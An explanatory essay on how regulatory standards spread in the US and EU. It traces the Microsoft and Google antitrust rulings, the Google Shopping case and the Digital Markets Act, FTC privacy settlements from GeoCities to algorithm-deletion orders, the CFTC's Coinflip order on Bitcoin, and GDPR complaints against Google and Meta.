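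The court said that Microsoft's main justification, that a copyright holder may license its work as it likes, "borders upon the frivolous". It compared this to arguing that people cannot be liable for how they use their own baseball bats. But the court did let Microsoft forbid manufacturers to automatically launch a different interface that kept the user from ever seeing the Windows desktop, because that would drastically alter Microsoft's work and forbidding it did little harm to competition.

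The appeals court upheld the central charge that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but it threw out the trial judge's order to split the company in two. Later authorities still applied the court's test, as they had applied the broad reading of "unfair" from *Sperry & Hutchinson*.

Several features helped the test spread. The full court adopted it unanimously, so it binds every federal trial judge in Washington, where the FTC and the Justice Department bring many of their cases. Its steps do not mention software. Defendants had less reason to resist it than they would a flat ban, because the court had used it to condemn some clauses and uphold another.

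### Google and Meta in the same courthouse

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, applied the test to Google and found that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search. Google had paid billions of dollars to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. It argued that rivals had been free to bid for the same contracts, and American courts do sometimes treat such bidding as healthy competition. Mehta rejected this "competition for the contract" argument at the outset, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*.

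The main dispute is how much of the *Microsoft* ruling applies to Google. Nobody could know whether Navigator would ever have displaced Windows, so the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Microsoft's conduct "reasonably appear[ed] capable" of helping to maintain its monopoly. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, argues that judges should use this lenient standard only when the conduct's effect on the monopoly is similarly unknowable. Google's rivals already offer a close substitute, ICLE says, so any exclusive deal by Google could take some distribution from them, and the standard would make every exclusive deal by a dominant company illegal. That goes too far, since the government must still show harm to competition and the company can still justify its contract. But the lenient standard makes the government's task easier in cases where better evidence of the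 actual effect may be available.

Google argues in its May 2026 appeal brief that Mehta applied the wrong legal standard at nearly every stage, according to PPC Land's *google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states are also appealing, because Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports. Both appeals go to the D.C. Circuit, which normally hears cases in panels of three. A panel cannot overrule a decision of the full court, such as *Microsoft*, so Google's easiest route is to argue that its case differs from *Microsoft* or that Mehta misapplied that ruling.

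Google lost a second monopoly case in 2025, over the technology for selling advertising on websites. The Justice Department filed the case in Virginia, where the *Microsoft* ruling does not bind trial judges. Judge Leonie Brinkema drew on the approach of her region's appeals court and rejected the government's claim about one of the markets, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*.

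Meta, the owner of Facebook, won its case without a ruling on its conduct. The FTC had sued in 2020, alleging that the company had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A government has to prove monopoly power before a court applies the *Microsoft* steps, and the FTC failed to do so. It had defined a market for keeping up with friends that consisted of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records that by the time of the trial Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok and YouTube. With those two services in the market, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

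The FTC lost its case against Meta because of timing. It had sued under a provision that lets it stop only conduct that "currently violates the law or imminently will", as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains, so it did not matter whether Meta had been a monopolist when it bought Instagram. By contrast, the government sued Microsoft while the fight over browsers was still going on. An authority that waits until the market has changed may never get to use a favourable precedent.

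### Google Shopping and the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission's Google Shopping case took a different path, from a contested decision to legislation. Price-comparison websites, including the British site Foundem, began complaining about Google in 2009. The Commission opened an investigation in November 2010 and spent much of 2013 and 2014 negotiating commitments. The talks failed, and in June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

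The Commission objected to two practices in combination. Google placed its own shopping results in a box with pictures at or near the top of the search page. It listed competing comparison sites as ordinary links, which its ranking algorithms tended to push down. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. It ordered Google to treat rival services and its own equally, but let Google choose how.

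The FTC had already examined Google's treatment of competing specialist sites and closed that part of its inquiry in January 2013, partly because it thought the changes to the results page could plausibly be improvements. The European outcome depended on whether the strict test from *Bronner* (1998) applied, which the parties disputed for seven years. In that case, a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, and the Court of Justice held that a dominant firm has to share something it has built only if, among other conditions, competitors cannot do without it. Google argued that the Commission was in effect making it share its results page, and so had to meet this test. The Commission saw Google's conduct as an older kind of abuse, the use of dominance in one market to gain ground in another.

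The General Court sided with the Commission on this in November 2021. It overturned only the finding that Google's conduct might have harmed competition in general search, and it upheld the fine. It also rejected Google's argument that it should not be fined under a novel theory, an objection much like the one the managers in *Chenery* had raised about rules made after the fact.

On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal. Google already let competing sites onto its results page but treated them worse than its own service, so *Bronner* did not apply. The Court relied on particular facts and did not condemn all self-preferencing, the practice of a company favouring its own products. Comparison sites depended on traffic from Google, users mostly clicked on the first few results, and the sites could not effectively replace the visitors they lost. A dominant firm in another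 market can try to distinguish the ruling on any of these facts. Six weeks later the same court rejected the Commission's appeal in its much older case over Intel's rebates, so the Google judgment did not reflect a general willingness to defer to the Commission.

By then, the EU had already written a broader version of the 2017 decision into law. The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in December 2020, while Google's first appeal was pending, and the EU adopted it in September 2022. Article 6(5) bars designated "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies. Gatekeepers are very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has, among other things, at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The ban has applied to the first gatekeepers,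 including Google's parent company Alphabet, since March 2024, six months before the final judgment.

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act left out most of what Google had spent years contesting. The Commission does not have to define a market, prove dominance or show that the ranking harmed competition, and the gatekeeper cannot defend itself by proving that users benefit. That makes the rule quicker to enforce, but it also bans self-preferencing that might be harmless under the Court's reasoning. The ban would have stood even if Google had won its appeal in 2024.

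The 2017 decision was easy to copy in this way because its principle of equal treatment fits in a sentence and applies as easily to an app store or an online marketplace as to a search page. Italy's competition authority had already applied a similar idea to Amazon, fining it in December 2021 for favoring sellers who used its logistics service. In the US, a Senate committee approved a bill with a comparable ban in January 2022, but the full Senate did not vote on it that year.

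In March 2025 the Commission informed Alphabet of its preliminary view that Google Search still favoured the company's own services, including shopping. The Commission's first fines under the DMA, a month later, concerned other conduct, including Meta's demand that users either pay or accept tracking.

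## Settlements: rules made without a judge

Judges ultimately decided the cases over Grundig's contract and Google's shopping results, but American privacy law developed almost without them. The United States has no general privacy statute for businesses, so since the late 1990s the FTC has relied on its power to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices. Nearly every company it has accused of violating privacy has settled.

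A settlement with one company can set a standard for a whole industry. Lawyers advise other companies to do what the order requires, and the agency's staff reuse the complaint's legal theory and the order's wording in later cases. The FTC's first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, shows how this began.

### GeoCities

GeoCities hosted personal home pages for more than two million members. Its application form marked some questions as "optional", including those about income and marital status, and the company said it would not release the answers without permission. In August 1998 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that GeoCities had disclosed these answers to outsiders, who used them to target members with advertising. GeoCities had also claimed to run a children's club and contests itself, but outside volunteers ran them and kept the children's details.

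The case against GeoCities rested on a modest legal theory, that a company deceives people if it lies about what it does with their data. No general federal law required websites to have a privacy policy, so a site that made no promises faced little legal risk. The remedy went much further, with a 20-year order that required GeoCities to post a notice explaining what information it collected, how it would use it, who else would receive it, and how members could see it or have it removed. GeoCities also had to get a parent's consent before collecting details from children aged 12 or under. The Federal Trade Commission's *GeoCities; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (1998) calls these requirements "fencing-in provisions", meaning they are intended to prevent future violations.

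GeoCities denied the charges. It had gone public two days earlier, and Tech Monitor reported that it wanted to settle quickly and had assured investors that the terms would not seriously harm the company. A company in that position has little reason to spend years disputing whether the FTC can require a privacy notice.

The FTC's head of consumer protection, Jodie Bernstein, called the GeoCities case "a message to all Internet marketers". Commissioner Orson Swindle was more careful. When the order became final in February 1999, he wrote that a remedy for GeoCities' violations did not mean that other commercial sites were breaking the law. Lawyers passed on the broader message anyway. Wiggin and Dana's *Beware the FTC Is Monitoring Your Online Privacy Notices Policies* listed the items that the FTC had required in its orders against GeoCities and Liberty Financial, and any business could use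 the list as a template for its own notice.

Congress passed a law requiring parental consent for children's data in October 1998, two months after the FTC announced the settlement. The FTC had already asked for such a law, so the settlement probably did not cause it. No such statute required the rest of the GeoCities notice.

### Consent orders as case law

Law professors Solove and Hartzog (2014) give the best-known defence of this system in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*. They argue that the settlements work much like common law, which judges build up one case at a time. Of the 154 privacy complaints they reviewed, all but six came with a settlement, and only one case had produced a court opinion. Legally, a consent order is more like a contract between the FTC and one company than a precedent, but the officials and lawyers who corresponded with Solove and Hartzog treated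 the orders as precedents in practice.

Chris Wolf, who ran the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells, read every order as soon as the FTC issued it and warned clients against conduct that had led to earlier cases. Toby Levin, a former FTC lawyer, recalled that internal memos proposing a new case typically cited earlier complaints and orders. If an order did not get enough attention, she said, the agency might bring another case over the same practice or send warning letters. Many state consumer protection laws direct courts to consider the FTC's interpretations, so a theory from a settlement can influence state cases too.

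The agency also reused its remedies. In 2011 Google settled charges over Buzz, its short-lived social network, and agreed to a "comprehensive privacy program" with a responsible manager, risk reviews, staff training and outside audits. Facebook's settlement later that year copied the language.

The FTC's legal theories changed more gradually. GeoCities had broken explicit promises about who would see its members' data. In 2002 the FTC filed a complaint against the drugmaker Eli Lilly, which had promised confidentiality but accidentally revealed personal information about users of its Prozac website in an email to 669 people. The FTC faulted the company for failing to train and supervise the employee who sent the email. By 2009 the agency was accusing Rental Research Services, which sold personal information, of unfair data security even though the company had made no promise about security.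 Each theory was close to earlier ones, but together they amounted to a general duty to protect personal data, and almost no judge had considered whether the statute created that duty.

Companies rarely tested the FTC's legal claims in court because settling was cheap. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Courts also tended to defer to the agency's reading of the law, although the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves. Breaking a settlement order costs far more. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over a breach of its Buzz order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019.

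The agency also chose cases it expected to win. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, told Solove and Hartzog that staff "wouldn't bring a close case to the Commission". That may be fair to the companies concerned, but it means the FTC developed its theories against companies with weak defences, and lawyers then applied them to everyone else.

Critics doubt that this is really common law. In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014), Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and his adviser Rybnicek argue that case-by-case development has failed to define "unfair methods of competition", the antitrust part of the same law, and that the FTC should issue formal guidelines. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* instead urges the agency to move closer to a true common law. Industry advocates complain that closed-door settlements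 regulate whole sectors, according to *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018), a study of 798 consumer protection matters.

Solove and Hartzog are convincing about how lawyers use settlements, and they acknowledge that the FTC faces less opposition than a party in court. Their comparison with common law is weakest on how rules get tested. Judges sometimes rule against the party bringing the case, as the D.C. Circuit did when it let Microsoft keep one of its restrictions on computer makers, and those rulings show where a prohibition stops. The FTC's settlements include only accusations that ended in an agreement. The orders' consistency is also weak evidence that the theories are right, because one agency wrote all of them, whereas a court that follows another court has had the chance to disagree.

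### Wyndham and LabMD

The hotel company Wyndham did fight the FTC in court. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times and allegedly compromised the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers, according to Gibson Dunn (2015). The FTC sued, alleging that Wyndham's weak passwords and lack of encryption and firewalls were unfair to consumers. By then the agency had brought more than 50 data security cases, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), but no appeals court had ruled on its authority to bring them.

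Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit unanimously let the case proceed. It held that Wyndham was "not entitled to know with ascertainable certainty" what standards the FTC expected, as quoted in Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015). That stricter notice applies when a court defers to an agency's interpretation, but Wyndham itself had insisted that the FTC had no rule or contested decision on data security that deserved deference. The court would therefore interpret the statute directly, and Wyndham needed only fair warning that its conduct might violate it. The legal test is whether a practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The court thought Wyndham should have seen the risk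 after the second attack, if not before.

The judges gave past settlements a limited role. They said that courts regularly consider material that is neither a regulation nor a ruling on the merits, as Solove noted on his blog at TeachPrivacy, and they pointed to five earlier FTC cases involving similar security failures. They found the complaints useful because these described what companies had done wrong. But they agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were of little help in understanding the law, because the orders contained no admission of liability and dealt with future conduct. JD Supra therefore calls the ruling a split decision, since the court refused to treat settlements with other companies as standards that Wyndham had to meet. Wyndham settled that December and accepted a 20-year security programme, so no court ruled on whether its security was unfair.

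LabMD, a medical testing company, litigated its case to a final order. Someone there had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file of patient information. According to Midpage's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a security company called Tiversa downloaded the file, offered LabMD its services, and gave the file to the FTC after LabMD refused. The FTC's in-house judge dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence that consumers had suffered substantial harm. The commissioners reversed him and ordered LabMD to set up a "comprehensive information security program reasonably designed" to protect consumers' data.

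Companies had been signing similarly worded orders for years when the Eleventh Circuit threw out the one against LabMD in *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The court rejected the order because it did not tell LabMD to stop any specific act. It instead required the company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", as quoted in Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*. If the FTC later asked a court to punish LabMD for leaving out a security measure, and experts disagreed about whether that measure was reasonable, the order would not settle the question and the judge would end up supervising the company's security.

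The two rulings conflict less than they may seem to. In a case like Wyndham's, a company can argue about what was reasonable before a court finds that it broke the law, but under an order like LabMD's, it can't make that argument until it faces sanctions for disobeying. The LabMD ruling also has influence outside the Eleventh Circuit, because a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national company can usually choose the Eleventh.

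LabMD won its appeal, but the court did not decide what the law requires. It assumed that the company's security was unfair and ruled on a point that took up only six pages of both sides' briefs, according to Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018). LabMD's refusal to settle exposed a defect that years of agreed orders had not, and the FTC responded by writing more specific orders, as its head of consumer protection, Andrew Smith, explained in 2020. The FTC still requires security programmes. In June 2026 it ordered an education technology company to strengthen its programme and delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

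### Deleting the model as well as the data

The FTC has long made companies delete data they should not have collected. In 2019 it extended this requirement to products built with the data. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used a personality quiz to collect Facebook users' information and profile voters. The FTC's order covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that information (Mintz, 2024). Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the FTC decided the case unopposed, though Mintz, a law firm, calls the order a settlement.

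The next major use of algorithm deletion was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with the wrongly obtained data. The order called these "Affected Work Product", which made the clause easier to reuse. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes the Cambridge Analytica case as the groundwork for the Everalbum order.

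Lawyers now call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the practice of making wrongdoers give up illegal profits. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* finds that other enforcers and private litigants have adopted it and that it now extends well beyond unlawfully collected data. In 2023, for example, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a face recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete images and the algorithms developed from them, although the FTC's main complaint was about how the company had used the system.

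The phrase "in whole or in part" deserves much more scrutiny than it has received. Deletion seems proportionate for a face recognition model trained mostly on one app's photos, but the same words could require a company to destroy a model trained on billions of documents because of a tiny share of its data. A company with a valuable model would argue that it should only have to retrain the model or pay compensation. Cambridge Analytica had no business left to defend, and Everalbum and Rite Aid agreed to their orders, so none of them made that argument in court.

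The latest use involved a company that the FTC had not accused of anything. In March 2026 the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas, alleging that OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai despite its privacy policy (PPC Land, *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*, 2026). Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and it has confirmed that it also deleted the models it trained on them (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026). It is unclear whether Clarifai acted because of the FTC, questions from a member of Congress or the bad publicity.

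The FTC may be losing interest in making companies delete data and algorithms. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletion as among "the more extreme measures", though he said that all options remained open, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. The order bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). This is close to the original GeoCities theory. Because the deletion remedy rests on settlements, new leaders can abandon it without having to overcome a court ruling. They can also undo a settlement, as the FTC did when it set aside its order against the AI writing service Rytr, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*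 (2025).

### Coinflip and Bitcoin

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US derivatives, contracts such as futures and options whose value depends on something else. Its authority depends on the word "commodity", which the Commodity Exchange Act defines to include farm products such as wheat, along with other goods, services, rights and interests in which people trade futures contracts "presently or in the future". Before 2015 the agency had never formally found that Bitcoin met this definition.

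In September 2015, the CFTC (2015) announced that it had charged Coinflip and its chief executive, Francisco Riordan, with running an unregistered trading platform, and had settled with them at the same time. Coinflip ran Derivabit, a website for trading Bitcoin options that had about 400 users between March and August 2014, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Brings First Bitcoin Enforcement Action* (2015). The site had already shut down by the time of the announcement. The order found that Bitcoin "and other virtual currencies" were commodities, as Skadden's *CFTC Asserts Jurisdiction in Bitcoin Markets* (2015) notes. Its discussion of the question was only a few sentences long.

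Riordan neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to Goodwin (2015), and under the CFTC's order he did not consent to anyone else using them in another case. FinTech Law Report's *CFTC Asserts Jurisdiction over Bitcoin Derivatives* (2015) called the order's direct impact "minimal". Its indirect impact was much greater, because the agency could cite it as a published position when it turned to larger companies.

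Courts began to agree in 2018. In *CFTC v. McDonnell*, the agency accused a New York man, who represented himself in court, of taking customers' money for virtual currency trading and advice that he did not provide. Judge Jack Weinstein, in Brooklyn, noted that the CFTC had first classified virtual currencies as commodities in the Coinflip order. He reached the same conclusion from the ordinary meaning of "commodity" and the Act's definition, and he let the CFTC pursue fraud in the sale of the currencies themselves, even where nobody was trading derivatives.

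Six months later, defendants in Boston made a more serious challenge. The CFTC had accused them of fraud in selling a virtual currency called My Big Coin, and they argued that it could not be a commodity because nobody traded futures in it. Judge Rya Zobel rejected the argument. She read the Act as covering categories of goods, so it was enough that My Big Coin was a virtual currency and that people traded futures in another one, Bitcoin. In 2024 a judge in Chicago ruled that two much less familiar tokens were also commodities. These were all trial court rulings, but the CFTC's view had become the normal starting point, including in its case against Ooki DAO, an online collective that lost by default.

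It is hard to know how much the Coinflip order influenced later courts. The Act's definition of a commodity is broad, and courts might have read it the same way without the order. The CFTC's position had also grown stronger by then, since large Chicago exchanges had started trading Bitcoin futures in December 2017. In 2015 a well-funded opponent could have argued that Bitcoin had too little futures trading to qualify, and asked which "other virtual currencies" the agency meant and why. The CFTC might still have won, but it would have had to give reasons, and coin issuers would have learned earlier whether the label depended on the individual coin or the whole category.

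Exchanges and coin issuers had far more at stake in the answer than Coinflip did, but they had no chance to object. The CFTC filed and settled the Coinflip case on the same day. The FTC, by contrast, publishes its proposed consent orders for public comment, and it allowed 60 days for comments on the GeoCities order.

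## Complaints: how outsiders set the GDPR's agenda

The FTC and the CFTC chose their own defendants. Data protection authorities have had less say, because the GDPR lets anyone complain to them and requires them to deal with the complaint. In the law's first four days, two campaign groups filed complaints against the largest American technology companies. European courts are still considering the questions those complaints raised about consent and personalised advertising.

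### The first four days

In the weeks before the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, Facebook asked every user to accept new terms of service. Users who refused could download their data and delete their account but could not keep using Facebook, according to a decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022).

On the first day the GDPR applied, noyb, a group newly founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, attacked such consent screens as "forced consent". It filed very similar complaints with four authorities, against Google's Android system in France, Instagram in Belgium, WhatsApp in Hamburg and Facebook in Austria. It filed each one on behalf of a local user, under a clause that lets non-profit groups represent individuals. It used four authorities so that they would have to coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

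The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net followed on 28 May with complaints against Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. It had started recruiting complainants on its website in mid-April, before the law applied. La Quadrature du Net (2018) acted for 8,540 people in its complaint about LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and JD Supra counted 10,569 people behind the complaint against Facebook.

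Both groups wanted to know whether a company may refuse to serve people who will not accept personalised advertising. The GDPR does not answer this directly, but authorities judging whether consent is "freely given" must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to data use that the service does not need. noyb read this as an outright ban on such conditions, which is a stronger reading than the words require. A regulator might have preferred to start with an easier question and a smaller company.

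### What the duty to handle complaints leaves open

A data protection authority must investigate each complaint "to the extent appropriate" and keep the complainant informed. If it fails to handle the complaint, or gives no update for three months, the complainant can go to court. The European Commission has much more freedom in competition cases. Since the 1992 *Automec* judgment, it has been able to reject complaints that do not matter enough to the EU as a whole.

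The Court of Justice has enforced the duty fairly strictly. In December 2023 it held that national courts must be able to review the substance of an authority's decision on a complaint, not only whether the authority looked into it. In January 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian who had sent his national authority 77 complaints in about twenty months. It held that the authority could not refuse to act because of the number alone and would have to show that he intended to abuse the system.

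Authorities have more freedom in deciding how to end a case. An employee of a German savings bank repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, and the regulator in Hesse took no further action. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an authority need not impose a fine or any other corrective measure if the company has already put things right and no such measure is needed.

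An authority also decides how widely to investigate and, within limits, how quickly. France and Ireland made those choices very differently.

### France and Google

France's regulator, CNIL, took up both groups' complaints about Google. In September 2018 its inspectors went through the steps of setting up an Android phone and creating a Google account. On 21 January 2019, less than eight months after the complaints, CNIL fined Google €50 million. It was CNIL's first GDPR fine and the largest in the EU up to then, according to Hunton's *CNIL Fines Google €50 Million for Alleged GDPR Violations*.

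CNIL objected first to Google's privacy information. Google used a layered notice, a short opening text with links to the details. Users needed five or six steps to get full information on how Google personalised ads or tracked their location. CNIL accepted that the first layer could not contain everything but thought it should give a better overview, according to Data Protection Report's *First multi-million euro GDPR fine* (2019).

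The second objection was to how Google obtained consent. Google put the setting for personalised ads behind a "More options" button and ticked the box in advance. Users who ignored that button agreed to all of Google's purposes at once. The EDPB's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019) explains why this consent was invalid. Consent is "unambiguous" only if the user acts to give it, and "specific" only if the user gives it separately for each purpose.

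None of this settled whether Google could require consent as a condition of having an account. Google told CNIL that it relied on consent, so CNIL could find the consent defective without asking whether it was freely given. This made the case easier, and CNIL could prove it largely from screenshots. La Quadrature du Net's *First sanction against Google following our collective complaints* (2019) complains that CNIL was "fully silent" on the main question and left out YouTube, Gmail and Google Search. The narrow scope probably also explains why CNIL finished so quickly.

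Google appealed, arguing that the Irish regulator should have handled the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that uses personal data across the EU answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. Google's European headquarters were in Dublin. But the Council of State (2020), France's highest administrative court, found that Google's American company alone decided how Android used people's data, so Google had no main establishment in the EU and no lead authority. Any national authority could therefore act on its own territory. The Irish regulator had publicly said in August 2018 that it was not Google's lead authority. For the same reason, Italy could later act alone against ChatGPT, and several countries could act separately against the face recognition company Clearview AI.

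Google gave its Irish company new responsibilities for European data on 22 January 2019, the day after CNIL fined it. La Quadrature called the move a "shameless pirouette" and feared that it would leave later cases with an overloaded Irish regulator. CNIL could still act against Google under separate rules on cookies, which the one-stop shop does not cover. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over advertising cookies. It began those cases with its own checks of the two companies' websites.

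The Council of State upheld the original fine in June 2020, noting that a link to information on how long Google kept data appeared only on page 68 of one document. Google had asked the judges to refer two questions to the Court of Justice, including whether a single click could give consent for several purposes if users could adjust their choices on a second page. The judges saw no need, relying on *Planet49*, an October 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice had rejected consent by pre-ticked box. The French decision on consent therefore matched law that already applied across the EU, while the criticism of Google's layered notice had formal authority only in France.

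The Council of State also held that CNIL did not have to tell Google how to comply. Lawyers could turn the FTC's order against GeoCities into a checklist, but the Google decision gave other companies an example of a consent screen that failed and no example of one that would pass.

### Ireland and the contract argument

The Facebook complaint followed the usual one-stop-shop procedure. The Austrian authority forwarded it to Ireland, where Facebook's owner, now called Meta, has its European headquarters. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the dispute goes to the Board, which normally needs a two-thirds majority to settle it.

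The GDPR sets no deadline for the lead authority's first draft decision, and until that draft exists, the other authorities can do little beyond taking temporary emergency measures in their own countries. The lead authority may also lack the staff for its caseload. Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020) report in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* that the number of technical staff varied greatly between countries in 2020, but the one-stop shop assigns cases by where companies are based.

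Ireland received the complaint on 30 May 2018 and opened its inquiry on 20 August. It sent out its draft decision in October 2021, more than three years later. The parties disagreed about the law, but the final decision calls the essential facts "simple and not in dispute", so gathering evidence cannot explain much of the delay.

Meta had relied on users' consent before the GDPR. In 2018 it switched to another of the GDPR's six legal bases, which allows a company to use personal data when necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Meta argued that users who clicked "I accept" had agreed to a contract for a personalised service, including personalised advertising. noyb replied that Meta was still demanding consent but calling it a contract.

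The Irish draft largely accepted Meta's argument. The regulator reasoned that Meta could not have forced anyone to consent because it did not rely on consent. It also considered personalised advertising central to the bargain between Meta and its users, and so concluded that the GDPR did not rule out the contract basis in principle. It proposed to fine Meta only for failing to explain its legal basis clearly. The proposed fine for Facebook was €28 million to €36 million.

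Ten of the 47 authorities that saw the drafts objected, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. Most of them took a much narrower view of the contract between Meta and a user than the Irish regulator did, and thought its core did not need personalised ads. The disagreement matters for other companies because if a company's own terms determine what is necessary, it can avoid asking for consent by describing whatever it does with data as part of the service. Still, the Irish regulator had a point, since advertising pays for Facebook and most users presumably know that.

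On 5 December 2022 the Board ruled that Meta could not rely on the contract basis for behavioural advertising, which targets people according to what they do online. It also told the Irish regulator to add a finding that Meta had breached the fairness principle and to raise the fines. The regulator adopted its final decisions on 31 December and announced them in January 2023. It fined Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, and gave it three months to comply.

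By then four years and seven months had passed since noyb's complaints. Meta had used the contract argument across the EU throughout, so two of the continent's largest social networks had operated under a reading that the Board would eventually reject. La Quadrature's complaints also took years. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, more than six years after the 8,540 users had signed up. From 2027, an EU regulation adopted in November 2025 will normally give lead authorities 15 months to produce a draft decision.

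The Board had also told the Irish regulator to open a new investigation into all of Facebook's and Instagram's data use. The regulator refused, called the instruction "open-ended and speculative", and sued the Board. The EU's General Court dismissed the regulator's three cases on 29 January 2025, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025). Other authorities can therefore limit how far a lead authority narrows a complaint.

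### Pay or accept tracking

Meta has repeatedly changed how it justifies personalised ads or what choice it offers users.

| From | Meta's approach | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Contract with the user | Board rejected it, December 2022 |
| April 2023 | Meta's own "legitimate interests" | Court of Justice rejected it, July 2023; Board ordered a ban, October 2023 |
| November 2023 | Consent or a paid subscription | Commission found a breach of the Digital Markets Act, April 2025 |
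| November 2024 | As before, plus a free version with less personalised ads | Commission pressed for further changes, 2025 |
| January 2026 | Revised choice between fully and less personalised ads | Consumer groups objected, March 2026 |

A company may use data for its legitimate interests if the user's rights do not outweigh them. The Court of Justice rejected Meta's use of this basis in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. The case began with the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, rather than with noyb or La Quadrature. The authority opened an investigation of Facebook in 2016. In February 2019 it banned the company from combining data from its services and from other websites without users' consent, finding that this abused a dominant position. Meta challenged the ban, and a German court referred the data protection questions to the Court of Justice.

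In its judgment of 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider the GDPR when deciding whether a company has abused its dominant position, as long as it cooperates with the data protection authorities. The Court also held that data use is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to something integral to that contract. Meta could not rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for its advertising, because users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to profile them for ads without their consent.

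Complainants had raised the question about contracts with data protection authorities, but the answer that bound every company in the EU came through a case that a competition authority had opened on its own initiative. The contract argument has since failed under other laws too. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge in Lagos rejected it as a basis for profiling Nigerian users of Facebook and Instagram.

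The Court of Justice was less clear on whether consent is freely given. A company's dominance does not by itself make consent invalid, but it counts against the company. Users must be able to refuse without giving up the service, so the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Court did not specify what fee would be appropriate.

In July 2023 the data protection regulator in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, used the emergency procedure to ban Meta's behavioural advertising there temporarily. At its request, the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's regulator on 27 October to ban Meta from relying on contract or legitimate interests as a legal basis for this advertising anywhere in Europe. Three days later Meta announced that users could either accept personalised ads or pay at least €9.99 a month for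 no ads. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint about this model in November. In April 2024 the Board advised that large platforms would usually not obtain valid consent if users could only pay or accept tracking, and that they should consider offering a free version that used less personal data.

Meanwhile, the European Commission opened a case on the same model under the Digital Markets Act on 25 March 2024. Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to offer users a "specific choice", and to obtain consent as the GDPR defines it, before it combines their personal data across services. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million and Apple €500 million in its first two decisions finding that companies had broken the Act, according to Network Law Review's *Competition Stories*.

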